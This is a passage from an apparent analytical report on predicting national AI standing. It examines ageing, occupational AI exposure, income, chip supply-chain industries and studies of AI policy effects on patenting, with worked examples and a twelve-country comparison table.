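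The controls were region, income per person, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990. The estimate of β was 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. If one country's ratio rises by 20 percentage points more than another's, which is roughly the gap between Germany and the United States, the effect over the period is:

0.73 × 0.20 × 21 years ≈ 3 robots per thousand workers

Ageing accounts for about half of the difference in robot growth between Germany and the United States. It alone explained 35% of the variation among 60 countries, which is a lot for one variable.

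Causation could also run the other way, since a country with many well-paid factory jobs attracts young migrants and so ages more slowly. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted ageing from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not a response to robots. The estimate barely changed, at 0.78. They also found that ageing before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, which makes it less likely that the link between ageing and robot adoption merely reflects some permanent feature of these countries.

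Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample leaves out Japan, often the first example people give, because the definition of a robot in its statistics changed in 2000. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had few robots and whose age structure depends heavily on immigration.

### Does ageing predict the use of generative AI?

There is little theoretical reason to expect ageing to speed up the adoption of generative AI. Robots replace the manual workers that ageing makes scarce, while generative AI mostly helps with writing, analysis and other office work, which older people can keep doing. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no effect of ageing on the adoption of computers, which are probably the closest earlier parallel to chatbots.

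The study of robots by Acemoglu and Restrepo offers little support for the common reply that Japan and South Korea will have to automate their offices too because they are running short of workers of every kind. Once they had accounted for the balance between older and middle-aged people, a change in total population made no difference to how many robots a country bought.

Generative AI use also declines with age. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of South Korean workers, found that 63.5% had ever used it and 51.8% had used it for work. Use was highest among people in their twenties and thirties and fell steadily among older workers. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) also found that the odds of using it declined with age. The gap between men and women there was 5 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 and 17 points among those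 over 65.

The age mix alone can produce a noticeable difference between countries. Suppose that in both hypothetical countries, Norland and Sudria, half of workers under 40 use AI and a quarter of older workers do. If people under 40 make up 50% of Norland's workforce and 35% of Sudria's, the adoption rates are:

- Norland: 0.50 × 50% + 0.50 × 25% = 37.5%
- Sudria: 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 25% ≈ 33.8%

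In the original example, the adoption rates were 38% and 33%, and the difference was attributed to Norland's early start in schools and public offices. A younger workforce could account for most of that gap, so a study has to adjust for age before it can show that a strategy raised adoption.

Age cannot account for the largest gaps in adoption, such as the 40 points between the Emirates and the United States. The two standard examples of ageing countries also differ. South Korea, which was ageing faster than any other country in the robot study, has an adoption rate more than twice the world average. Japan's population is older still, but its companies rank near the bottom of IMD's list for the use of big data.

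The available data are also badly suited to the question. Microsoft's adoption rate covers people aged 15 to 64, so it misses the quarter or so of Japanese people over 65 who still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the estimates come largely from Windows users, with adjustments for computer ownership and mobile use. If those adjustments are less accurate for older people, the comparison between old and young countries will be inaccurate.

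Until someone repeats the 60-country test with generative AI as the outcome, a forecaster should not count ageing in a country's favour when predicting adoption, and should ignore it when predicting notable models or compute. Ageing deserves more weight in predicting the use of AI in factories. If governments start to count AI-controlled robots as part of their national position in AI, ageing would raise the forecasts for Germany and South Korea years before the robots arrived.

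## Income, occupations and industries as predictors

The number of AI researchers in a country and the age of its people are poor predictors of how many people there use AI. The jobs people do are a better predictor, since a chatbot can do more for an accountant than for a farm worker. The products that a country's companies make help little in predicting adoption, but they show which countries supply the machines, memory and materials for AI chips.

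### From occupations to national AI exposure

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, turned employment statistics into a single number for each country. They call it national AI exposure, which is the average share of work that AI could speed up, weighted by how many people hold each occupation. For a country i, the formula is:

nᵢ = Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ × eⱼ) / Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here cᵢⱼ is the number of people in occupation j, and eⱼ is that occupation's exposure, a score from 0 to 1. Each occupation has the same score in every country, so only the mix of jobs differs. An example with three occupations and invented scores shows how this works for the two hypothetical countries, Norland and Sudria.

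| Occupation | Exposure | Workers in Norland (million) | Workers in Sudria (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.45 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Shops, factories and other services | 0.25 | 1.2 | 13.5 |
| Farming | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

- Norland: (0.9 × 0.45 + 1.2 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15) / 3.0 = 0.28
- Sudria: (15 × 0.45 + 13.5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.15) / 30 = 0.345

Sudria is more exposed because half of its workers have office jobs, compared with 30% in Norland. Population has no effect because the formula divides by total employment.

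The real scores come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. Its researchers asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks from a Polish database of 29,753. Experts corrected the answers, and the researchers used them to train a model that scored the remaining tasks. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Murugan and colleagues averaged these scores within 40 broad groups of occupations, because most countries publish employment figures only at that level. They then combined the averages with ILO employment data for 141 countries.

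National exposure ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, with Singapore close behind Luxembourg. Office and professional jobs make up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in farming.

Applying one score everywhere is a strong assumption, since a software engineer in New Delhi may do different work from one in San Francisco. The 40 groups are also so broad that one includes both lawyers and musicians. The choice of scores barely affects the ranking of countries, though. Two alternative sets, both built from American job descriptions, gave rankings that correlated at about 0.99 with the original. A bigger problem is that China, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Qatar are missing, and several of them matter a good deal for forecasting national positions in AI.

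### Fit with actual use of AI

Murugan and colleagues compared exposure with three measures of AI use. Anthropic publishes how much people in each country use its chatbot Claude, relative to the working-age population, OpenAI ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person, and Microsoft estimates the AI adoption rate. Researchers usually summarize such a comparison with R², the share of the variation between countries that the predictor accounts for, from 0 to 1.

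| Predictor | Claude use (114 countries) | ChatGPT rank (88 countries) | Microsoft adoption rate (106 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Income per person | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| White-collar share of jobs | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Income and white-collar share | 0.863 | 0.908 | 0.670 |
| Income, white-collar share and exposure | 0.863 | 0.909 | 0.671 |

Exposure alone fits all three measures well. An increase of 0.10 in exposure, roughly the gap between India and the United States, is associated with about 12 times as much Claude use and an adoption rate about 20 percentage points higher.

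The last two rows of the table, however, show that exposure improves the fit by at most 0.001 once a country's income and white-collar share are included. With all three predictors, the estimated effect of exposure cannot be distinguished from zero, and it is slightly negative for two of the three measures. Income alone also predicts the use of both Claude and ChatGPT better than exposure does.

A country's exposure to AI is close to a restatement of its income and white-collar share. White-collar share alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries, and income alone for 77%. Because each occupation has the same exposure score in every country, a country's exposure mostly reflects how many of its workers have desk jobs. Exposure is therefore a good summary of why rich countries use more AI, but forecasters can predict adoption from income and white-collar share without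 using the ILO's data on thousands of tasks.

Exposure also measures what AI could do for workers, not whether they use it. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. Yet other research that Murugan and colleagues cite finds that women are less likely to adopt AI.

The exposure figures are more useful for forecasting which economies AI could disrupt, but a country's own job mix can understate its exposure. Tajikistan's exposure is only 0.222, but remittances equal 47.9% of its GDP, and most of them come from Russia, whose exposure is 0.298. Murugan and colleagues put Tajikistan at 0.300 after adding this income. They assume that AI's effect on jobs in Russia would carry over to migrants' earnings there, which is uncertain because migrants often do manual work that AI affects less than the average Russian job.

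### Income and the countries that do not fit

Microsoft's own researchers reached a similar result with income alone. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and the AI adoption rate. In mid-2025, adoption averaged 15% worldwide and was between 25% and 45% in most rich countries.

Part of that correlation comes from how Microsoft builds the measure:

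adoption rate = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile factor

People in rich countries own more computers, so the second term rises with income even if computer owners everywhere are equally interested in AI. The Claude and ChatGPT figures, which come from the companies' own records, correlate even more strongly with income, so the method alone doesn't explain the correlation.

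The researchers make a second adjustment for countries where few people let Microsoft collect usage data, blending the local figure for AI use with the world average. If a country's opt-in rate is half the world's, the world average makes up half of its figure. This pulls some European countries towards that average and makes their exact ranks unreliable.

The two largest exceptions to the income trend were the United Arab Emirates, at 59.4% in mid-2025, and Singapore, at 58.6%. Norway came third with 45.3%. The United States, at 26.3%, and Denmark, at 26.6%, were below the trend for their income.

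The exposure figures make the Emirates look stranger still. Their exposure is 0.281, lower than that of the United States (0.323), probably because so many people there work in construction, transport and domestic service. On the fitted relationship with Microsoft's data, the Emirati adoption rate should be about 9 points below the American one:

(0.323 − 0.281) × 204 ≈ 9

By the second quarter of 2026 it was 40 points above. Office work had seemed a possible reason why the Emirates are so far ahead of Qatar. The low exposure figure is some evidence against that, although the two can't be compared directly because Qatar isn't in the data. Singapore's high exposure accounts for about 9 points of its 31-point lead over the United States.

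Both governments had pushed AI into public services for years, so the gap between their actual and expected rates could reflect an effect of policy. It could equally come from a large expatriate workforce, widespread English or something nobody has measured. Income, occupations and exposure together leave a third of the variation in Microsoft's rates unexplained, so such factors could matter a good deal.

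Adjusting for occupations in the same way strengthens the case for Norland's policy. Norland's exposure is 0.065 lower than Sudria's, so its expected adoption rate is about 13 points lower, but its actual rate is 5 points higher (38% against 33%). Norland's younger workforce could account for about 4 of the 18 points between the expected and actual rates, and its early start in schools and public offices may have produced some of the remaining 14. With only one pair of countries, the difference could still be due to chance.

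Income predicts the difference in AI adoption between rich and poor countries much better than it predicts differences among rich ones. Adoption in France was 40.9% in mid-2025, far above Denmark's, although Danes earn considerably more on average. Many of the fifty or so countries that published AI strategies in 2017–2020 are rich, so the worldwide correlation of 0.83 between income and adoption probably overstates how well income would rank them.

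Income also cannot explain quick changes in adoption. South Korea's adoption rate rose by almost 15 percentage points in the year to mid-2026, while the American rate rose by less than 7. Neither country's income or mix of jobs changed enough in a year to account for the difference.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2017

Both studies show associations, but neither tested whether income and white-collar share in 2017 predict adoption today. The adoption figures date from 2025 and 2026, most of the employment data are from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers fitted their lines to outcomes they already had.

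Income would probably have passed such a test. Countries' ranking by GDP per person changes slowly, and a forecaster in 2017 had a good reason to choose income. Misra and colleagues show that access to electricity, internet use and digital skills all follow GDP per person, and the first two were well documented by then.

Occupations are harder to use as a predictor. The best-known estimate available in 2017 was made in 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who found that the risk of computers replacing workers fell as wages and education rose. A forecaster who applied their scores to national employment would have expected AI to matter most in countries with many low-paid jobs, nearly the opposite of what the ILO's scores imply. The scores that Murugan and colleagues use reflect the later knowledge that language models are best at reading and writing, so using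 them to test 2017 forecasts would rely on hindsight. White-collar share is easier to justify, because office workers had also been quick to take up computers and the internet.

### The products that a country's companies make

A country can be very important to AI even if its people make little use of it and its companies build no leading models. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan have no entries in Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025, but nobody could train a frontier model on current hardware without their companies.

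Liu and Turobov mapped countries' positions in the AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity, grouped into 14 layers. A country holds a position in an element if a company headquartered there supplies it, or if a company of any nationality produces it on the country's territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its companies but only one through production on its territory. Vietnam holds one through its companies and four through production on its territory, including chip assembly and testing.

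They then compared the positions of 47 countries and territories with 117 policy and regulatory documents, most of them from those governments and the rest from the EU and the OECD. About a third of all references to the supply chain concerned four elements: public subsidies, bodies that set standards, rules on where data is held, and national datasets. About a third of the elements did not appear in any document.

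The neglected elements are mostly in the physical middle of the AI supply chain, according to *Третину глобального ланцюга постачань AI уряди не помічають* (2026), an account of the companion paper, *The invisible AI supply chain*, in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение. They include chip design, packaging and testing, and AI server manufacturing. Governments also hardly mention the software for designing AI chips, even though three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate it.

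Japan has the widest gap the magazine reports. It holds more positions than any country except the United States, with 101 companies active in 69 elements, but its government's documents name three of those elements. The United Kingdom is active in 41 elements, and its AI policy also names three. The policy omits chip design, the business of the Cambridge company Arm.

These counts weight every position equally, so a country with one irreplaceable supplier looks weaker than one with twenty ordinary suppliers. A government may also support an industry that its AI documents don't mention. Japan's government, for example, has spent heavily on new chip factories since 2021 under a separate semiconductor policy. Still, the comparison shows that a forecaster who reads only AI policy will get a poor list of a country's industrial strengths.

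### Four chip industries that came before the strategies

The industries that now make Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan important in AI are all more than thirty years old. The last column uses Microsoft's figures.

| Country | Main contribution to AI chips | Start of the industry | Focus of its AI strategy, 2017–2020 | Adoption rate, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, 1987 | Talent, research centres, uses in industry | 26.4% |
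| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 1984 | Business use, research and data, public trust | 36.3% |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Memory chips, 1983 | World rankings, technology, new kinds of AI chip | 25.9% |
| Japan | Silicon wafers, insulating film, other materials | 1970s and 1980s | Training in data science and AI | Below 25.1% |

**Taiwan.** TSMC was founded to manufacture chips for other companies and design none of its own, which suited Nvidia and other chip designers without factories. By 2021, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung together had nearly 75% of the world market for contract chipmaking, according to Perera, Silverberg and Clauser (2021) in *Semiconductors Global Policy Review*. *Big Tech in Taiwan*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined 17 US technology companies and concluded that many, if not all, rely to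 some extent on chips made in Taiwan.

When Taiwan's government launched its AI plan in January 2018, it funded research on AI chips, but mainly on those for phones, cameras and other small devices. The demand that raised Taiwan's importance came from data centres, and TSMC could meet it because it already had the factories and engineers.

**The Netherlands.** The electronics company Philips and the equipment maker ASM International founded ASML as a joint venture in 1984. ASML spent decades developing the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs to make its most advanced chips. The Dutch government's 2019 AI plan focused on using AI well, with sections on business, research and public trust, so a reader could easily have missed the country's importance as a supplier of chipmaking equipment.

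Trade figures do not show the Dutch position either. The credit insurer Atradius estimated in August 2026 that Asian economies supply 65% of measured exports of goods that AI depends on. The trade magazine Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports from the same study that the Netherlands ranks 11th by value. That is high for its size, but none of the ten exporters above it can sell the machine that ASML makes. The totals also include ordinary routers and servers. Atradius lists Hong Kong and Singapore among the largest exporters, probably in part because goods pass through their ports.

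Компьютерное Обозрение notes that German and American companies control some of ASML's critical parts. Germany therefore has some influence over the chip supply chain through its optics and laser industries, which are much older than its AI strategy.

**South Korea.** South Korean companies entered the memory business in earnest in 1983. Thirty years later, SK Hynix produced the first high-bandwidth memory, which was a niche product until AI chips needed it in large amounts. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), which Taiwan's diplomatic service promotes, treats South Korea as dominant in this type of memory, even though Taiwanese officials have good reason to stress their own industry.

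Of the four governments, South Korea's came closest to identifying the country's real strength. Its 2019 strategy included AI chips, with a plan to develop designs that process data inside the memory. But the country became important because of a product that companies had by then been selling for six years.

Japan's position is the least visible because it lies in materials. Ajinomoto, best known for food seasonings, controls more than 95% of the world's supply of the insulating film inside advanced chip packages. UK Investor Magazine's *Beyond TSMC* traces such companies' advantage to their entry into the chip industry in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japan led the world in memory chips. They stayed in materials after Japan's memory makers declined.

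After setting training targets in 2019, the Japanese government turned its AI policy to models, where Japan is weak. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, reports that the government will commit up to ¥1 trillion over five years to a domestic foundation model, with ¥387.3 billion in the 2026 fiscal year and the rest depending on progress. A SoftBank-led consortium will build it. The aim is to rely less on American and Chinese AI, so this budget, like some of the funded commitments in the strategies, reflects a gap rather than a strength.

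### Forecasting a place in the supply chain

A forecaster could have seen all four positions before 2020. Market shares for chip manufacturing and memory were public, and in July 2019 Japan's government tightened exports of three chip materials to South Korea, which made South Korea's dependence on them front-page news in both countries. MacroPolo's *Supply Chain* (2020), an American think tank's study of emerging technologies, already called Japan and South Korea the main nodes outside the US-China rivalry.

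The persistence baseline therefore works well here. A forecaster who listed the leading countries for each chipmaking step in 2017 and predicted no change would have been mostly right nine years later. Building a rival takes factories, trained engineers and customer trust earned over years, and even the two largest powers are far from doing without foreign suppliers. *AI Supply Chains*, the Japanese research institute RIETI's announcement of a talk by the historian Chris Miller, says that no country is close to self-sufficiency in chip technology.

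Forecasts that assume current leaders will stay ahead have failed over longer periods, and sometimes over shorter ones. Japan's memory makers lost their lead to South Korean companies in the 1990s. In 2017 the American company Intel was still among the leaders in manufacturing advanced chips, but within a few years TSMC had clearly overtaken it. These forecasts have held up better for countries than for companies. Samsung was the world's largest memory maker in 2017, so it was the obvious choice to lead in memory for AI, but SK Hynix became Nvidia's main supplier. Both companies are South Korean, so the country kept its place.

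It was harder to know which steps would matter. High-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and insulating film were all small specialised markets in 2017. A forecaster who correctly identified the holder of each would still have had to foresee that data centres would buy AI chips by the million. The list of 137 elements dates from 2026 and reflects what people have learned since 2017, so using it to grade forecasts from that year would bring in hindsight. A fairer test would take a list of chipmaking steps from a 2017 industry report, record each country's share by headquarters and by territory, and compare both with today's shares. Steps that became important later would count as misses, because the method gave no warning of them.

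Government policy also helped build some of these industries. Taiwan's government provided almost half of TSMC's starting capital in 1987, after more than a decade of paying for chip research and training engineers abroad. A forecaster in 2017 could treat TSMC as a structural factor like any other, but for officials deciding whether to write a plan, it is also an example of one that worked. That plan targeted a specific industry, came with funding and took about thirty years to give Taiwan its present weight in AI.

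## Whether adopting a strategy changes the outcome

Taiwan's government backed TSMC, and the island now leads the world in making advanced chips, but one famous success cannot show how often government plans work. Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without each plan, for failures as well as successes.

That estimate is separate from whether strategies predict well. Norland, the smaller of the two hypothetical countries, may have gained from a strategy that was a poor forecast, and the countries with bold strategies can turn out to be the leaders even if those strategies did not help them.

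### Comparing inventors before and after a policy

In *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, Liu, Moshirian and colleagues tried to measure how AI policies affect inventors' work in 42 countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form needs four numbers. Suppose that every 100 AI inventors file the following numbers of patents a year in Norland and in a country with no AI policy.

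| | Before Norland's policy | After Norland's policy | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 100 | 120 | 20% |
| Country with no AI policy | 75 | 99 | 32% |

Comparing Norland with its own past suggests that the policy raised patenting by 20%. Comparing the two countries after the policy suggests a gain of 21%. Both comparisons mislead, because patenting was growing everywhere and Norland started ahead. If Norland's patents had grown as fast as the other country's, its inventors would have filed 132. The estimated effect is therefore:

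120 / 132 − 1 ≈ −9%

This estimate depends on the assumption that both countries would have grown at the same rate without the policy. Researchers can't test this directly, so they check whether the countries grew at similar rates beforehand. Liu and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends among individual inventors before the policies began.

The study drew its policies from the OECD's database of more than 1,000 entries. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each description ten times, and the study kept those labeled as national AI policies at least seven times. It measured outcomes using about 1.6 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019 and assigned inventors to countries by home address. It then compared each inventor's yearly record before and after the country's first AI policy, so lasting differences in talent between inventors do not distort the result.

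The comparison group for each country consisted of inventors in countries that had not yet adopted an AI policy or never did. Comparing later adopters with earlier ones can bias the estimate, because patenting in the earlier adopters may still be changing in response to their own policies.

### Fewer patents, but more unusual ones

Liu and colleagues call a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year has closely similar text. After a country's first AI policy, its inventors' work changed as follows relative to the comparison group.

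| Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Share of an inventor's AI patents that are novel | 2.8 percentage points higher |
| Number of novel AI patents | 3.4% higher |
| Number of AI patents | About 9% lower |
| Average citations per AI patent | About 30% lower |
| AI patents weighted by citations | About 37.5% lower |

The declines are relative, as in the Norland example. Inventors in adopting countries filed more patents than before, but their output grew more slowly than that of inventors elsewhere. The two citation results are less certain than the others, since neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

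The researchers explain the pattern with a J-curve, in which output dips before it rises. On this view, governments pay for risky projects that private investors avoid, and inventors spend several years on attempts that mostly fail before a few succeed. In line with this, novel patents are 0.8 percentage points more likely than others to receive no citations, but about twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1%.

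The timing only partly fits the J-curve. The gap with the comparison group began to close three years after the policy. By the eighth year, adopting countries were ahead on patents in the most-cited 1% but still behind on total patents.

American data make the promise of later breakthroughs less convincing. US inventors must disclose government funding in their patents, so Liu and colleagues could compare funded and unfunded work. Funded AI patents were 17.6 percentage points more likely to be novel, but only about half as likely to reach the most-cited 1%. The researchers argue that public money is meant for such projects, since private investors would have paid for those that were clearly going to succeed. But the same result would appear if officials were poor at choosing projects. An earlier version of the paper, *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity*, gave that explanation more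 weight, though its estimates were much the same.

### Testing the result

Liu and colleagues ran several placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. In one, they assigned policy dates to countries at random, up to 1,000 times. About 3% of the runs produced a decline in patents comparable to the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Another placebo test is more troubling, because patents outside AI should have changed much less if AI policies caused the decline. The researchers describe the non-AI effects as much smaller, but their estimate for the number of non-AI patents is a 9% decline, the same as for AI patents. For citation-weighted patents, the declines are about 33% outside AI and 37.5% within it. The non-AI estimates are less precise and not statistically significant, but that is a weak reason to treat them as zero. Slower AI research could have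 held back other fields, as the researchers suggest, but it would have to have caused a decline of the same size across all other technology. It seems at least as likely that patenting overall was growing more slowly in the adopting countries for some other reason.

Misclassified patents could also blur the difference between the two groups. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on labels from the US patent office. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found that only 40.5% of the patents the office's model labels as AI concern AI, and that the model misses more than 60% of AI patents. Their replacement model finds 91% of AI patents, and 97% of the patents it selects concern AI. Repeating Liu and colleagues' study with better labels would show whether AI patents really behaved like the rest.

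The size of the declines depends on the method too:

- Adjusting for GDP per person halves the fall in citation-weighted patents, from 37.5% to about 18%.
- Leaving out the United States and China, the two countries most likely to dominate the result, barely changes the 9% fall in the number of patents.
- An alternative method for policies that start in different years removes the fall in the number of patents entirely. The fall in citation-weighted patents shrinks to about 16%, and the gain in novelty to one percentage point.

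The gain in novelty is therefore the best-supported result, although it is small and the test on non-AI patents did not cover it. The decline in the number of patents is doubtful.

Separate estimates for 25 countries give the J-curve some support, since countries with larger gains in novelty tended to have larger falls in patent counts (correlation −0.41). But novelty and patent counts both fell in seven European countries, including the United Kingdom, Germany and France. Most of these falls in novelty are too small to distinguish from zero. In China, patent counts rose by about 13% relative to the comparison group, with no clear change in novelty.

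### The first AI policy is rarely the strategy

Liu and colleagues chose early programmes as each country's first AI policy because governments usually follow a first policy with others. For the United States, they used a robotics research programme from 2011, eight years before the American AI Initiative. They used a 2012 supercomputing project for Japan and the 2015 founding of the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, for the United Kingdom. For Canada, they used a directive on automated decisions that they date to 2016, a year before the country's AI strategy. In the United States, they found that AI's share of National Science Foundation grants rose from about 7% in 2010 to 10% in 2012.

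That choice suits a study of public support for AI, but it means the results barely cover the strategies of 2017–2020. Thirteen of the 25 countries adopted their first policy in 2017 or 2018. The data end in 2019, so the study follows these countries for two years at most, and none contributes to the recovery that starts in the third year. Only the United States adopted a policy early enough to have data for the eighth year. The end of the J-curve's upward part therefore depends largely on American patenting, which had many causes between 2011 and 2019 besides a robotics programme.

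The study comes closer to testing strategies themselves when it breaks policies down by kind, using the OECD's four categories. According to the earlier version of the paper, the governance category includes national AI strategies, coordinating bodies, public consultations and the government's own use of AI.

| Kind of policy | Change in novel share (percentage points) | Change in number of AI patents |
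|---|---|---|
| Governance, including national strategies | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Financial support, such as research grants | 2.4 higher | About 9% lower |
| Computing, skills and networks | 3.6 higher | About 14% lower |
| Guidance and regulation | 2.3 lower | About 8% lower |

This is some evidence that inventors respond more to money, equipment and rules than to the document announcing them. The evidence is limited because the figures don't distinguish a strategy with no effect from a consultation with no effect, and a strategy may lead to grants that are counted under another category. European governments also wrote most of the guidance and regulation, so the results for that category may partly reflect whatever else was slowing European patenting. Still, a published strategy alone gives a forecaster little reason to expect more from a country, and a budget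 for grants or computing gives a better one.

### What patents miss

Even a precise estimate of a strategy's effect on patents would be a poor guide to its effect on frontier models. Liu and colleagues report that inventors in China filed about half of the world's AI patent applications in 2019, compared with 20% for the United States. But the United States leads China in notable models. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, found that China leads in the number of patents and the United States leads in citations. Fang and colleagues report that Chinese inventors draw more on recent American inventions than American inventors draw on recent Chinese ones.

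Patent counts can miss much of a country's AI activity. Inventors in the United Arab Emirates filed 369 AI patents in the 14 years that Liu and colleagues studied, one fewer than inventors in Luxembourg, and the researchers recorded no AI policy budget for the country. The Emirates would seem to hardly matter on these figures, yet it leads in AI use and has a campus planned in Abu Dhabi.

Patent counts also miss some work, because companies can keep a training method secret or publish it as a paper instead. To test whether AI policies had made inventors more secretive, the researchers looked at patents with military uses and found no significant change. But that test covers secrecy for national security, not a company's wish to hide its methods from competitors.

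### Public money for AI companies

Besides giving grants to researchers, national and local governments in China run venture capital funds that buy shares in young companies. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced these investments through up to four layers of intermediate funds and found that government funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is far more than most of the national AI strategies promised, but the paper defined AI companies broadly, including any whose registration mentioned terms such as "big data" or "automation".

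The government funds chose weaker companies than private investors did. At the time of investment, the average privately backed company had produced three times as much software as the average government-backed one. But the government-backed companies then grew faster, raising their software output by around 500% by the end of 2023.

Measuring growth as a percentage favors companies that started small. Suppose a government-backed company goes from 2 software products to 12 and a privately backed one from 6 to 30. The first has grown by 500% and the second by 400%, but the second has added 24 products and the first only 10. In the actual data, privately backed companies also ended with more software in total.

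Public money may also have drawn in private money. Of the companies that received both, 71% got the government's money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when its money had arrived through another fund. They responded most to government investments in companies that had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors learn something from the government's choice, perhaps that the company fits official plans, but acknowledge that they may also have valued the political connections.

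None of this shows what the same companies would have done without government money. Officials may have known which local companies were about to grow, and funded companies that would have grown anyway. Beraja and colleagues call for more evidence on whether the gains justify the cost, and they warn against assuming that the approach would work in countries with different markets and politics.

*Shaping Innovation* (Baquie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Monetary Fund, better accounts for governments' tendency to back industries that are already doing well. It covers industrial policies such as subsidies and export incentives in 177 countries and 31 manufacturing sectors from 2009 to 2019. It isolates the policy changes that followed moves in other sectors and by politically distant countries, because such moves can provoke retaliation whether or not a sector at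 home is booming. On average, these policies did not increase patent applications by domestic inventors within four years.

The two exceptions were low-carbon technology and infant industries, meaning sectors whose companies are young, in debt and close to the technological frontier. Many AI companies fitted that description in 2017, so the average result may be too pessimistic for AI, although the study covers manufacturing rather than software.

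Baquie and colleagues also found that one additional protectionist measure raised patent applications by foreign inventors by 1.4% within two years, after which the effect faded. These inventors had probably filed existing inventions early to protect them in a market that was about to grow. A government that counts patents after adopting a policy could easily mistake the rise for its own success.

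The three studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they cover different recipients and outcomes. Liu and colleagues also found that policies aimed at companies with fewer than ten employees were associated with about 10% more AI patents and a lower share of novel ones, while policies aimed at research institutions were associated with about 13% fewer patents and a higher share of novel ones. Public support for small companies may therefore show up in output within a few years, as it did among the Chinese companies, while support for research takes longer to judge. Nearly all the strategies included support for research, so a scorer who looks only at the first few years after a strategy could miss much of any benefit.

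## Comparing strategies and structural factors on the same countries

Evidence about what national AI strategies caused doesn't show how well they predict outcomes. This section compares strategies and structural factors as predictors in the same twelve countries, using structural figures for 2019, strategies published by the end of 2020, and outcomes for 2025 or early 2026. Twelve countries are too few for firm conclusions, but a reader can check every result by hand.

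### The data

| Country | Ambition code | Funded commitment, % of GDP | GDP 2019, $ trillion | GDP per person 2019, $ thousand | AI investment 2013–2024, $ billion | AI investment 2025, $ billion | Notable models 2025 | Adoption rate, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 0 | 21.4 | 65 | 471.4 | 285.88 | 50 | 31.3% |
| China | 3 | 0 | 14.3 | 10 | 119.4 | 12.41 | 30 | 16.4% |
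| United Kingdom | 3 | 0.003–0.009 | 2.8 | 42 | 28.2 | 5.90 | 1 | 42.2% |
| Canada | 2 | 0.001 | 1.7 | 46 | 15.3 | 4.28 | 1 | 37.3% |
| Germany | 3 | 0.021 | 3.9 | 46 | 13.3 | 3.89 | 0 | 31.1% |
| France | 3 | 0.012 | 2.7 | 40 | 11.2 | 4.36 | 1 | 47.8% |
| Japan | 2 | 0 | 5.1 | 40 | 5.9 | 1.11 | 0 | 22.5% |
| South Korea | 3 | 0.023 | 1.6 | 32 | 9.0 | 1.78 | 5 | 37.1% |
| India | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 2 | 11.3 | 4.09 | 0 | 17.6% |
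| Singapore | 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 65 | 7.3 | 1.82 | 0 | 63.4% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | 0.42 | 43 | 3.3–4.2 | Under 0.97 | 0 | 70.1% |
| Israel | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 44 | 15.0 | 3.58 | 0 | 38.1% |

The investment figures and model counts come from Stanford HAI. The adoption rates come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which covers all twelve countries.

Germany's funded commitment figure uses the €5 billion in its 2020 update, which was published before the cut-off. The table gives a range for the United Kingdom because the British deal combined programmes of different lengths, but the country ranks fourth at either end of that range. Seven countries had no new money in their strategies and are scored zero.

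Ideally, the persistence baseline would rank countries by their AI investment in 2019, but for most countries Stanford HAI gives only a 2025 figure and a total for 2013–2025. The baseline in the table uses the difference between the two, which is investment from 2013 to 2024. By Stanford HAI's world totals, about three-quarters of that investment was made in 2020 or later, so the baseline includes investment from much of the period it is supposed to predict. This gives it an unfair advantage over the other predictors.

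### How rank correlation works

The most common rank correlation, Spearman's, starts from the difference d between each country's two ranks. For n countries without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

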